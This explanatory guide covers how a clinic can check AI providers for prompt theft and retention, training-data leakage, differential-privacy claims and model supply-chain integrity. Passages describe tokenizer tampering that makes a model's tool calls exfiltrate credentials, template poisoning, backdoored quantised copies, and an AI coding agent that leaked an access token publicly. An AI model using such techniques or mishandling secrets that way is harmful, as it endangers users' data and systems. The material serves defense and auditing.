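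A ZDR promise also binds only the company that makes it, not the others that can read the note on its way to the model. On OpenRouter, an endpoint is one provider's entry point for one model, and customers can restrict a request to endpoints with ZDR status. The default setting allows providers that may store data. Opting out of training excludes providers that train on prompts but still allows those that keep prompts without training on them.

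### How Dragos traced its prompts

Moore (2026) published the results in *Three breaches, endless leaks* on 19 November. Moore is Dragos's chief research officer and created Metasploit, a well-known security-testing tool. Each prompt carried canary tokens, which are planted fake secrets or unique links that raise an alarm when anyone uses them. KIberblick's *Dragos* (2026) lists hostnames, web links, passwords and keys for AWS, Amazon's cloud service. The AWS keys worked but opened only empty accounts that logged every attempt to use the keys.

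Dragos put each secret in one prompt and nowhere else. Suppose it put one key only in a request sent through a particular router at 14:05 on 27 October, marked for zero data retention (ZDR). If a stranger tries that key at 16:00, someone must have read that request. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* explains that Dragos could link each alarm to the exact prompt, model, router and privacy setting.

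An alarm does not show which company on the route leaked the prompt, so Dragos also mapped the routes. It put the address of an image on its own server in its requests, and any system that fetched the image revealed its internet address and the time. Dragos also sent slightly malformed requests. Each router wrapped its own error message around the one from the next system, which revealed the chain of systems. Dragos traced about 2,000 routes this way, and several hundred included a system it could not identify. One seller was adding about 1,000 hidden tokens to every prompt, which would break the clinic's requirement that the model receive its notes exactly as sent.

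### Prompts that attackers stole

The earliest of the three breaches began in mid-July, and none of the providers, which Dragos has not named, knew about it until Dragos told them. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) describes the largest breach, in which thieves took a couple of hundred AWS keys. Dragos had sent each key in a single request to one provider during a few short periods in late October, and the thieves took every request from those periods.

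Some of these keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran. Dragos infers that the attacker was copying traffic as it arrived. KBY Technologies adds that the copying may have happened before the provider's software applied any retention setting, in which case a ZDR flag could not have protected the requests. Nobody has publicly confirmed how the attacker got in.

Some of the requests stolen in the other two breaches were marked ZDR. Both providers may still have kept their promises, because an attacker inside the system can copy a prompt while the provider is processing it.

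The thieves tried some keys within hours, looked for stored files and further passwords, and tried to create accounts of their own. One attacker, working from a single rented server, used secrets from two of the providers, so the same person or group had probably broken into both. The providers were handling real customers' requests alongside the bait, and Dragos considers it almost certain that the thieves copied those too.

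### Prompts that companies kept or passed on

Dragos also found people who read prompts without breaking into any system. One marketplace gives each request to the seller with the lowest price. Sellers there offered models at low prices, turned on logging and collected the prompts. One person in France took passwords from two prompts and typed login attempts by hand. Customers' prompts could reach this marketplace without the customers choosing it, because a separate router was secretly forwarding some of its traffic there. The router's operator later told Dragos that the forwarding had stopped.

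The most extensive case involved a Chinese AI lab. Between July and October, its systems opened links from more than half of the prompts that Dragos sent to its models. The share was about two-thirds for prompts marked zero data retention (ZDR) or "no data collection", so the flags gave no visible protection. The same thing happened when Dragos sent prompts to US companies hosting the lab's models. A clinic that chose a US host to keep its notes out of China could still have sent them there.

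Dragos did not name the lab in its report, but The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026) relays a Reuters report that Dragos had identified the lab as MiniMax. In a notice on 24 November, MiniMax said its security monitoring had extracted links from some forwarded requests, stored them in security logs and automatically opened some of them. It acknowledged that OpenRouter had identified some of these requests as zero data retention (ZDR). MiniMax said it had recorded only links and internet addresses. It has since deleted the links from its logs and switched off the mechanism on the forwarding routes it has confirmed.

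The explanation is plausible, since security software often opens links to check for malware. But for a customer with a ZDR promise, storing part of a prompt is still retention. A link in a patient's note might also let anyone who has it open a private test result. MiniMax said it found no other sign that prompts or answers had reached third parties in the requests it checked. But Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax's models, told customers to treat any secret sent to three of those models as exposed.

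One incident is harder to explain by automatic scanning. Twenty-four days after Dragos sent a prompt, someone posted a link from the prompt in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters of the link, and concluded that whoever posted it had a stored copy of the full prompt. If the provider was MiniMax, staff investigating Dragos's complaint could have found the rest of the link in the security logs without having the whole prompt, but someone had still kept the link for 24 days.

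### What OpenRouter and other providers disclosed

On 22 November, OpenRouter announced that it had removed three providers and withdrawn ZDR status from 125 endpoints. It had not named the providers by 1 December, and they may not be the three that Dragos found breached. The 125 endpoints include some that OpenRouter removed as a precaution, so not all of them were proven to leak. OpenRouter found no breach of its own systems and notified all customers who might have been affected.

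OpenRouter is adapting Dragos's method to test providers continuously, and it will require evidence before restoring an endpoint's ZDR status. The clinic's reseller could do the same for its own providers, and the clinic can ask to see the results.

Three providers have published notices, which OpenRouter lists. The causes differ, and only one of the three involved stored prompts at the provider itself.

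| Provider | What happened | Theft or retention |
|---|---|---|
| Together AI | An AI coding agent put an access token in a public code repository; outsiders used it to download stored samples of prompts and search them for credentials | Both |
| Phala | An intruder could read requests on a server that lacked its full protections | Theft |
| Novita | A routing error sent some requests for MiniMax models on to MiniMax itself | Unplanned disclosure to another company, which may have kept the requests |

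Together AI made ZDR the default for new accounts only later, so the samples it stored did not necessarily break a promise. Fireworks AI had promised Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, that it would not retain data, but it broke that promise. KIberblick's *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet* (2026) quotes Notion's help page: "during our investigation we learned that data was retained".

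Notion learned this because of a theft. On 23 October, attackers broke into a cloud company that hosted development machines for Fireworks, and reached those machines the next day. Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) gives the dates that followed. On 2 November, Fireworks reported that intruders had accessed a small dataset, in which Notion found only artificial test data. Notion disconnected its systems the next morning. On 6 November, Fireworks warned that the intruders might also have taken customer data, and on 8 November it confirmed that the data they had reached included transcripts of customers' chats with Notion's AI.

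Fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces were affected, and most of the transcripts had no label showing who wrote them. The lack of labels would do little to protect the clinic's patients, whose names appear in the text of its notes. The clinic should also treat a provider's first account of a breach as provisional.

### How the clinic could run its own test

The clinic can run a smaller version of Dragos's test with invented patients, so no real data is at risk. A fake note might contain a link to a test result on a web address the clinic controls, or a password for a patient portal that doesn't exist. Some notes could also contain an AWS key, as if staff had pasted it in by mistake. A mix is useful because a thief who searches for cloud keys may ignore everything else.

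The clinic uses each token in a single request and records the time, route, model and privacy settings. It then divides the tokens into groups.

| Group | Where the tokens go | What an alarm suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Unsent | Nowhere | Strangers or automatic scanners are finding tokens without reading any prompt |
| In-house | Through the clinic's own software to a dummy server | The leak is at the clinic |
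| Direct | Straight to the provider, marked ZDR | The leak is at the provider or one of its suppliers |
| Reseller | Through the reseller to the same provider, marked ZDR | If the direct group is silent, the leak is probably at the reseller or at a company it added to the route |

The unsent and in-house groups are the controls. They reveal mistakes such as giving every token its own web certificate, which would list the token's address in public certificate logs. They would also show whether the clinic's antivirus software was opening the links.

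Comparing the other two groups helps locate a leak. Suppose the clinic sends equal numbers of tokens directly and through the reseller, and gets ten alarms, all from the reseller group. If both routes were equally likely to leak and the alarms were independent, the chance of all ten coming from that group would be 1 in 1,024. The clinic would still need to check that the reseller had used the same provider, because a reseller can switch providers without telling its customers.

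A login with a planted password is stronger evidence of a leak than an opened link, because a model with web search may open a link to answer the request but has no reason to try the password. The clinic should switch search off for the test.

The clinic also has to wait long enough for a leak to show. Thieves tried some of Dragos's keys within hours, but the links in the MiniMax tests were opened 40 to 130 hours after the request, according to 송 (2026), in *OpenRouter, 미니맥스 프롬프트를 제3자가 읽은 정황에 ZDR 표시 뗐다*. The Feishu link surfaced after 24 days, and one large US provider was still fetching a link more than two months after a single request to its search service. The clinic could check the results after a week, but it should keep the tokens active for at least three months. Dragos recommends planting tokens permanently and treating any use of one as a security incident.

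If an alarm goes off, the clinic should stop sending real notes by that route while it investigates. It can use Dragos's method and give the provider only the start of the token. If the provider's staff can supply the rest, they have a stored copy.

### What 3,000 silent tokens prove

Suppose the clinic sends 3,000 of these prompts through the reseller, waits three months and gets no alarms. If every prompt has the same chance p of causing an alarm, independently of the others, the chance of no alarms at all is (1 − p)^3000. This is the formula that applied to the accountant's samples. To find the 95% upper bound, the clinic sets this chance to 5% and solves for p:

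(1 − p)^3000 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001

The clinic can therefore be 95% confident that the rate of detectable misuse is below about 0.1%. For large samples, dividing 3 by the number of prompts gives almost the same upper limit.

| Prompts sent, with no alarms | 95% upper bound on the alarm rate |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

A clinic that sends 5,000 real notes a month could still lose up to five of them at a rate of 0.1%. The bound also applies only to the route tested, so a clinic that splits 3,000 prompts evenly among three providers gets a bound of 0.3% for each.

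Independence is the least realistic assumption, because theft comes in bursts. In the largest breach that Dragos found, the thieves took everything during certain periods. If the clinic sent all 3,000 prompts in one afternoon, it would learn about that afternoon and little else. It does better to send 100 a day for 30 days, at varying times. Even then, if a leak tends to affect all of a day's prompts or none of them, the clinic has only 30 independent observations. The upper bound on the share of bad days is

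1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 9.5%

or almost three days a month. Testing for a year would reduce this to about 0.8%, or three days a year.

### Copies that nobody uses

The bound of 0.1% covers only misuse that sets off an alarm. If people who read the prompts use one token in ten, they could have read up to 1% of the prompts without setting off an alarm in this test, or up to 10% if they use one in a hundred. The clinic can't know this fraction. A careful thief may use none of the tokens, either because they recognise the bait or because they want only the medical details.

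When nobody uses the tokens, the test provides no bound. A provider could store every note for years without opening a link, and the clinic would see the same result as if it had stored nothing. A canary test would not have detected Fireworks' retention until someone stole the data and tried a token. A provider could also train a model on the notes, and detecting that requires a different kind of test.

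To look for silent copies, the clinic could negotiate the right to have an independent auditor search the provider's logs, databases and backups for the planted tokens. A match would prove that the provider had kept a prompt. Finding no match would be weaker evidence, since the auditor might not have seen every store or been able to read encrypted copies. The clinic should tell only the auditor what the tokens are, because a provider that knew them could delete the copies containing them and keep the rest.

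## Measuring whether a model reveals its training data

Suppose the reseller offers to improve its summaries by fine-tuning a model (training an existing model further) on notes from the clinic and its other customers. It promises to delete the notes afterwards and says the finished model can't reveal any patient's information. Deleting the notes removes the risk of prompt retention, but the model's weights may still hold some of the text, and anyone who can query the model might be able to extract it. The reseller can support its claim with the results of attacks on the model, or with a mathematical proof of a limit on how much any one record influenced the model.

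### Extraction

An extraction attack gets a model to reproduce text from its training data. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) describes the standard test, in which the tester gives the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from known training text and counts a success if the model continues with the other 50 word for word. The paper also cites researchers who recovered entire copyrighted books, nearly verbatim, from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B after giving it a short passage from each. An attacker might give the reseller's model a patient's name and date of birth in the format of a clinic letter and see whether it continues with a diagnosis.

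A model can sometimes complete a text it hasn't memorised. If a note ends with standard advice about taking antibiotics, for example, a model that never saw the note could still complete it. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) describes a case where capable models reproduced comparable text from outside their training data at essentially the same rate as training text, because they were copying words already in the prompt. The reseller's tester should therefore run the same test on similar notes that the model never trained on, and report the difference between the two results.

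### Membership inference

A membership inference attack tries to determine whether a particular record was in the training data. A successful attack can be harmful even if the attacker already has the record. If the reseller trained a model only on notes from HIV clinics, for example, membership would reveal a patient's diagnosis.

In the simplest attack, the attacker measures how well the model predicts a record and guesses that the record was in the training data if the prediction is unusually good. This produces false alarms, because any model predicts some text easily. A stronger attack corrects for this by training many reference models like the target, some with the record and some without, and checking which group the target resembles. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) credits the idea to Shokri and colleagues.

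The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of members that an attack correctly flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that it wrongly flags. Researchers often summarise both in one number, the AUC, which is the chance that the attack scores a random member higher than a random non-member. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1.

For *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained more than 4,000 reference models to test how well the strong attack works. The attack's AUC stayed below 0.7 against models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters trained on their data once, as is common for large models. It rose to 0.797 against a model trained on its data ten times.

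They also tried to extract the records the attack flagged most confidently. Of the top 1,000, 713 were in the training data, but none was practical to extract. Even for the most exposed of these, each attempt had about a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, so an attacker would have needed about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance. A model can therefore pass an extraction test and still reveal who was in its training data.

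*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) suggests two reasons membership inference is weak against large models. A record that appears once among billions in the training data leaves little trace, and much of the text outside that data closely resembles text inside it.

The first reason may not apply to fine-tuning, where the dataset is smaller and the model may see each note several times. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 12B on emails from the energy company Enron, mixed with 3,000 invented ones that each appeared ten times. For the most unusual kinds of invented email, their attack perfectly separated these 3,000 from another 3,000 left out of training. Weak attacks on pretrained models therefore don't show that the clinic's notes would be safe if the reseller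 fine-tuned a model on them.

### Tests that detected dates instead of membership

Many earlier studies reported much better attacks, but their tests were often flawed. One popular test, WikiMIA, used Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017 as members and pages from 2023 onwards as non-members. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) describes a classifier that used only the words on each page, without querying a model. It flagged 94.7% of the members at an FPR of 5%, compared with 43.2% for the best published attack. Even a program that only searched for dates flagged 52.3%.

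Das and colleagues beat the published attacks in this way on all eight datasets they examined. *SoK* (2024), a review of the field, found strong differences between members and non-members in all six datasets it checked. A high score on such a test may show only that the two groups of text come from different years.

Two 2026 benchmarks avoid the problem in different ways. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used models whose developers had shuffled the training data and saved copies of the model during training. Text used in training before a copy was saved is a member for that copy, and text used afterward is a non-member. Because the data was shuffled, only chance separates the two groups. None of the six attacks tested did significantly better than guessing on Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The benchmark left out the strong attack that uses many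 reference models because that attack takes too much compute.

In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) instead matched members and non-members for wording and, where they could, for date and quality. They ran 18 attacks on models of 1 to 32 billion parameters, and the best reached an average AUC of 0.68. Dropping the matching raised some scores and lowered others, by as much as 0.42.

Results differ widely between kinds of text, which the average does not show. The more effective attacks averaged 0.90 on one set of curated maths problems with worked solutions, compared with about 0.6 or less on most other text. Repetition in the training data did not explain the difference. A good result on web pages is therefore weak evidence about patient notes, and the clinic should ask for a test on notes.

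### What differential privacy guarantees

A failed attack doesn't rule out a better one. Differential privacy limits every possible attack, including those nobody has invented yet. Let M be a training procedure that involves some randomness, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

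Suppose D contains one patient's note and D′ does not. S could be the set of models that would complete the patient's name with the right diagnosis. Under the formula, the probability of getting such a model with the note is at most e^ε times the probability without it, plus δ. If ε and δ are both 0, the note makes no difference.

The formula also limits what an attacker can learn about whether the note was in the data. The table assumes that δ is negligible.

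| ε | e^ε | A 1% suspicion can rise to at most | A 50% suspicion can rise to at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% | 73% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 6.9% | 88% |
| 4 | 55 | 36% | 98% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 97% | 99.97% |

At an ε of 8, the proof alone gives the patient little protection, though the real leak may be much smaller.

δ allows for rare results that break the e^ε limit. A procedure that did nothing except publish each record in full with probability δ would satisfy the definition. With 100,000 notes and a δ of 1 in 100,000, it would publish one patient's note on average. The clinic should therefore ask for a δ well below one divided by the number of records.

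Differential privacy doesn't stop a model from learning what many records have in common. If hundreds of medical notes show that a drug causes a rash, the model can learn this and apply it to a patient whose notes weren't in its training data.

### Why the protected unit matters

The definition compares datasets that differ in one record, so the guarantee depends on what counts as a record. For VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter model Google released in September 2025, a record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. The technical report *VaultGemma* (2025) gives a guarantee of ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence. Google split long documents into several sequences, and a document could appear in the training data up to seven times. Each copy counts as a separate record, so these values don't apply to a whole document that was split or repeated.

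If a patient's data appear in k records, the simplest bound for the patient is kε, and δ becomes

δ · (e^(kε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1)

For a short document that appears seven times, this gives an ε of 14 and a δ of about 2 in 100,000. Since e^14 is about 1.2 million, the proof then guarantees almost no privacy. A patient with seven notes would have just as little protection if the reseller protected each note separately, so the clinic should insist that all of a patient's notes count as one record. In *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the model, Sinha and McKenna (2025) also say that protecting whole users is better when the data clearly belong to particular users.

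Tests of VaultGemma show the same gap. Google ran the 50-token extraction test on about a million samples of the model's training data and detected no memorisation. In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi tested the model on 14,460 passages that each appeared at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of training text. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B, a similar model trained without differential privacy. In one case VaultGemma supplied the second half of a cryptographic hash, which it is very unlikely to have guessed.

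Diwan and colleagues had no access to VaultGemma's training data, so they don't know how often it contained each passage. Their result is consistent with Google's guarantee, which was not meant to cover text that many sequences share. But it means that "no detectable memorisation" applies to typical passages and not to widely copied ones.

### How DP-SGD works

The usual way to train a model with differential privacy is DP-SGD, short for differentially private stochastic gradient descent. In ordinary training, the computer takes a batch of examples and works out a gradient for each one, meaning the direction in which to adjust the weights so that the model predicts that example better. It then adjusts the weights by the average. DP-SGD changes this in four places:

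1. **Sample.** Each example enters a batch at random, with a fixed probability, so an attacker can't know which steps used it.
2. **Clip.** The computer shrinks any gradient g that is longer than a limit C, using clip(g) = g / max(1, ‖g‖/C), where ‖g‖ is the gradient's length. If C is 1, it divides a gradient of length 5 by 5 and leaves one of length 0.3 alone. A very unusual note can then pull on the model no harder than the limit allows.
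3. **Add noise.** The computer adds the clipped gradients together and adds random noise from a bell curve with standard deviation σC to every component of the total. It uses the noisy total to update the weights.
4. **Account.** Every step reveals a little more. A program called a privacy accountant combines the losses from all the steps and reports the total ε for a chosen δ.

VaultGemma's training took 100,000 steps, with an average batch of about 518,000 sequences and a σ of 0.614. The noise in each component was therefore about 61% of the most that one sequence could add to the total. This is enough to obscure one sequence's contribution but small compared with the combined contribution of thousands of sequences in the same direction, which is why private training needs very large batches.

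The proof covers only the data that went through these steps. Google reused a tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens) that it had built without differential privacy. Similarly, if the reseller fine-tunes an ordinary model with DP-SGD, the guarantee covers the clinic's notes but not the original training data.

The proof also assumes that the code follows the steps correctly. *JAX-Privacy* (2026), which describes the software library Google used, warns that the parts of a correct implementation depend closely on one another, while existing training libraries keep them loosely connected. This makes errors hard to avoid and find. The clinic also has to trust the reseller's account of the settings it used, unless the reseller can provide attested training records.

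### What the protection costs in quality

The table compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, a Google model of similar size trained without differential privacy, and with OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019. The scores are percentages from the VaultGemma report.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
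| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) | 62.0 | 68.8 | 61.8 |

Google concludes that private training now produces models about as useful as non-private models from five years earlier. Gemma 3's newer design probably explains some of its lead over VaultGemma, which follows the older Gemma 2 recipe.

The loss also shows in longer answers. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues had models write encyclopedia articles on science topics and checked each claim with software (*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, 2026). On average, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B. Gemma 2 2B, which was trained on the same mix of data as VaultGemma but is twice its size, scored 50.3%.

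Developers can also use DP-SGD only for fine-tuning, which is closer to what the reseller proposes. Google has fine-tuned models with several billion parameters this way internally, according to *JAX-Privacy*. *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (McKenna, Andrew and colleagues, 2026) presents tools for others to do the same. Ramesh and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on new Wikipedia articles and protected each 512-token sequence. For articles about AI, the share of correct claims was 37.7% without differential privacy, 33.8% at an ε of 16 and 31.6% at an ε of 8. The model scored 32.9% before fine-tuning, so the stricter setting produced no measurable gain in accuracy on these topics.

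A summariser may lose less performance than these figures suggest, because the note it summarises contains the facts it needs. In the table, VaultGemma trails Gemma 3 by the least on BoolQ, which also supplies the relevant passage. But the clinic should have doctors compare summaries from the private and ordinary versions before it chooses the private one.

### Auditing the guarantee

An auditor can check a claimed ε by attacking the model. Let S in the definition be all the models for which the attacker says "member". If the record was in the data, the probability of S is the attack's TPR, and if it was not, the probability is the FPR. The definition then becomes

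TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ

and therefore

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

Suppose an attack has a TPR of 20% and an FPR of 1%, and δ is negligible. Then ε is at least ln 20, or about 3.0. If the reseller had claimed an ε of 2, the claim would be false, because an ε of 2 allows a TPR of at most 7.4% at that FPR. The most likely cause would be a bug in the training code.

Early audits trained thousands of models to measure these rates. According to *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026), researchers later found that one training run is enough if the auditor adds many independent canaries to the training data. Canaries are invented records, and the auditor keeps similar ones out of the data for comparison.

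The number of canaries matters because the auditor only estimates the two rates. With 3,000 planted and 3,000 held back, 600 correct flags and 30 false ones give the rates above. At 95% confidence, and treating the canaries as independent, the auditor can claim an ε of at least about 2.6. With 100 in each group, the same rates support a lower bound of only about 0.8.

An audit gives a lower bound on ε, which can be far below the upper bound from a proof. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) reports audits of small image classifiers trained with a proven ε of 8. Even with specially designed canaries, the audits gave a lower bound of only about 0.4. The attack may have been too weak, or the proven bound too loose, since the standard analysis assumes an attacker who sees every training step and not just the finished model.

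Mitchell and colleagues show that the choice of canary can change an audit's result. They trained a model with so little noise that its formal privacy guarantee was practically meaningless. Audits with every earlier type of canary still stayed below the level they considered worrying, a TPR of 75% at an FPR of 25%, or an ε of about 1.1. The audit exceeded that level only with their own canaries, which they generated using a language model with its randomness turned up. Someone using only the older canaries might have declared the model safe. Mitchell and colleagues call a clean audit necessary but often insufficient, and recommend using DP-SGD as well.

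They also tested a common workaround, in which a company trains a model on private data and releases only synthetic text that the model writes. They fine-tuned a second model on 100,000 synthetic emails and attacked it. The attack was weaker than on the original model, but it still identified many canaries and reconstructed parts of some. If the reseller says it shares only synthetic notes, the clinic should ask for an audit of those notes too.

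The clinic should ask the reseller for ε, δ, the protected unit, and the number and type of canaries in its audit. An ε of 2 per patient with a clean audit would be strong evidence. A clean audit without a proof shows only that the auditor's attacks failed.

### Checking for training that nobody disclosed

The clinic may also suspect that a provider has trained on its notes without permission. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (2024) explains why attacking the model with real notes can't prove that it did. To know how often the attack gives a false alarm, the clinic would need to run it on an otherwise identical model that had not trained on those notes, and the clinic has no such model.

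The clinic can avoid this problem by inventing notes and choosing at random which ones to send. Suppose it writes 1,000 notes by the same method, sends one to the provider and keeps the rest secret. When the provider releases a new model, the clinic measures how well the model predicts each note. If the provider did not train on the note it received, that note has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the one the model predicts best. The clinic can repeat the test with more sets of notes to strengthen the evidence.

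The test requires an interface that reports the probability the model assigns to a given text, which the reseller may not offer. It can also easily miss training that did take place, because one short note in an enormous dataset has little effect on the model. Sending each chosen note ten times would make detection more likely, unless the provider removes duplicates before training.

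## Checking where a model came from and what was done to it

The reseller would probably start with a model that someone else had published on a model hub, a website where anyone can download models, and fine-tune it on the clinic's notes. If an attacker altered the files before the reseller downloaded them, the change could affect every summary the clinic receives. The reseller therefore needs evidence of the model's history, and the clinic can ask to see it.

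*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), by the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), divides the claims a company can sign about a model into three kinds. The table applies this division to the reseller.

| Claim | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | These are the files that the developer released | A signature over the files' hashes |
| Provenance | The reseller made this model from that base model, these notes and these settings | Signed build records |
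| Property | This model scored 59% on this test | A signed test result |

The person or organisation making each claim signs it, and the reader first has to decide whether to trust them. If the claim turns out to be false, the reader can tell from the signature whom to stop trusting.

### How model signing works

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) published a standard format for signing models in June 2025. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) describe it in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. A publisher can sign with a key of its own or use Sigstore, an open-source system that spares publishers from storing keys. With Sigstore, the procedure is as follows:

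1. The publisher's software computes a hash of every file in the model's folder, including the weights, the settings and the tokenizer.
2. It lists the files and their hashes in one document, the manifest.
3. The publisher logs in with an account from, for example, Google, GitHub or Microsoft. Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate that ties this account to a signing key, and the software signs the manifest.
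4. Sigstore records the signature in a public transparency log.
5. Before loading the model, the user's software checks that the signature is valid, comes from the expected account and appears in the log. It then hashes the files on its own disk and compares the results with the manifest. If anything differs, it should refuse to load the model.

If a hub altered a file, the last step would fail, so the user does not have to trust the hub. The short-lived certificate limits the damage from a stolen key, which a thief could otherwise use to sign malicious files for years. But someone who takes over the publisher's account can still produce valid signatures. The signing tool's documentation, Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), therefore advises publishers to watch the log for signatures they did not make.

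The user has to specify whose signature to expect, because a program that accepted any valid signature would also accept one from an attacker with a Google account. IBM's *Signature verification* gives users of its Granite models a command that includes the IBM address used to sign them.

CoSAI recommends signing a model as soon as training ends, because an insider could alter it between training and publication. It also recommends verifying the files immediately before loading them, even if the user already verified them after the download, because someone could have changed them on the server since.

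The clinic can't run this check itself, because it never holds the files. It can ask the reseller which signer its software accepts and whether the software repeats the check each time a server loads the model. If the checking program runs in a TEE, the hardware report can identify that program, so the clinic no longer has to rely on the reseller's answer.

### Why the signature has to cover every file

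A language model works with numbers, and its tokenizer converts text into numbers and back. In *Tokenizer Tampering* (Divyanshu, 2026), the security company HiddenLayer changed a single entry in a tokenizer file without changing the model's weights. The model produced the same numbers as before, but the tokenizer converted some of them into different text.

One such change sent every web link the model wrote through an attacker's server. Another replaced a harmless command with one that deleted a file of passwords. A third hid an instruction in each of the model's tool calls to send the user's credentials to the attacker. In the clinic's summaries, such a change could replace one dose unit with another wherever the model wrote it.

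A signature on the weights alone would still be valid after any of these changes. Fine-tuning doesn't rebuild the tokenizer's vocabulary, so the reseller's own model would still have the fault. *Tampered Tokenizers* (Holmes, 2026) reported in May that no public scanner could detect the attack. Holmes works for a consultancy that sells supply-chain security, but the recommended remedy, signing the whole model and verifying the signature before use, is free.

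Other small files create the same gap. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that uses templates, the files that wrap a user's text before it reaches the model. Many publishers sign only the weights or the packaged program, and people often edit the templates afterwards. According to the paper, signing the whole release and verifying it when the model runs would prevent the attack.

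Even a complete signature may not apply to the copy that a company runs. Many users run a quantised copy, which saves memory by storing each weight less precisely, for example in about 4 bits instead of 16. A third party often makes this copy, and the copy's hash differs from the one the developer signed. Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that whoever makes the copy can insert a backdoor and then validly sign the result. That signature shows who published the copy, but not that it faithfully represents the original.

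An outsider could check a quantised copy by repeating the conversion and comparing hashes. Liu and Tsai looked at the 200 most-downloaded repositories of models in GGUF, a common format for quantised copies, and could assess 198. None recorded everything an outsider would need under their protocol. For 148 of them, the original weights and any calibration data were available, and only a record of the software environment that made the copy was missing. GGUF has no field for this record.

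The problem looks fixable. Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild eight files from four repositories, all by the same publisher. They could reproduce one using only the publisher's descriptions. After they supplied a compiler setting and the precision used for each part of the model, they reproduced seven of the eight exactly on an ordinary server processor. The reseller can avoid most of this work by downloading the signed original and making its own quantised copy. The clinic should ask whether it does this.

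Few publishers offer all of this yet. NVIDIA has signed every model in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. IBM signs Granite models but calls the feature experimental, and OpenSSF describes a prototype for Google's Kaggle hub. Holmes considers the tools ready for production but says adoption is inconsistent.

### Ingredients and build records

A software bill of materials lists a program's components, and a bill of materials for AI extends the list to datasets, base models, licences and known limitations. A signature on a manifest doesn't provide this information. CycloneDX and SPDX are standard formats that let software read these lists. If someone discovers that a public dataset contains planted text, a company can search its bills of materials for every model that used the dataset.

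Build provenance records how the finished files were made. The best-known scheme, Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), describes itself as a set of guidelines that companies can adopt in stages. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), an SLSA provenance record names the system that did the build and lists the build instructions, parameters, environment variables, and hashes of everything the build used.

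| Record | What it would contain for the reseller's model | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Signed manifest | Every file's name and hash, and who signed them | How anyone made the files |
| Bill of materials | Base model, datasets, licences, known limitations | Whether the list is complete and true |
| Build provenance | Training system, script, settings, and hashes of the base model and the notes | Whether the inputs were safe to use |

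A company can write any of these records by hand, so an unsigned bill of materials is only the company's own claim in a standard format. A provenance record is stronger evidence if an automated build service creates and signs it, because the staff who prepared the model can't easily edit it.

Little information is available about most public models. For *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) collected records of 2.9 million models on the model hub Hugging Face. They generated a CycloneDX bill of materials from the public page of each of the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads. Automatic completeness scores averaged 54.3 out of 100, and no model scored above 68.7. Every bill had the model's name and version, but about 73% had a licence, 39% named a dataset, and only 211 bills had a meaningful description.

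Erfan and colleagues generated the bills themselves, so these figures measure how much publishers disclose, not how many of them issue bills. The score may understate what they disclose. Almost every bill got exactly 40% for one category, which suggests that the generator has trouble filling some of that category's fields. But the score also counts any entry, whether or not it is true, so a false dataset name scores as well as an accurate one.

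Companies that use AI report a similar lack of information. In a survey for *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), a British study by Plexal and Oxford University's cyber security capacity centre (GCSCC), 78% of participants said their organisation had limited or partial visibility of its AI supply chain. Only 18 people from 13 organisations took part, so the percentage is a rough indication at best.

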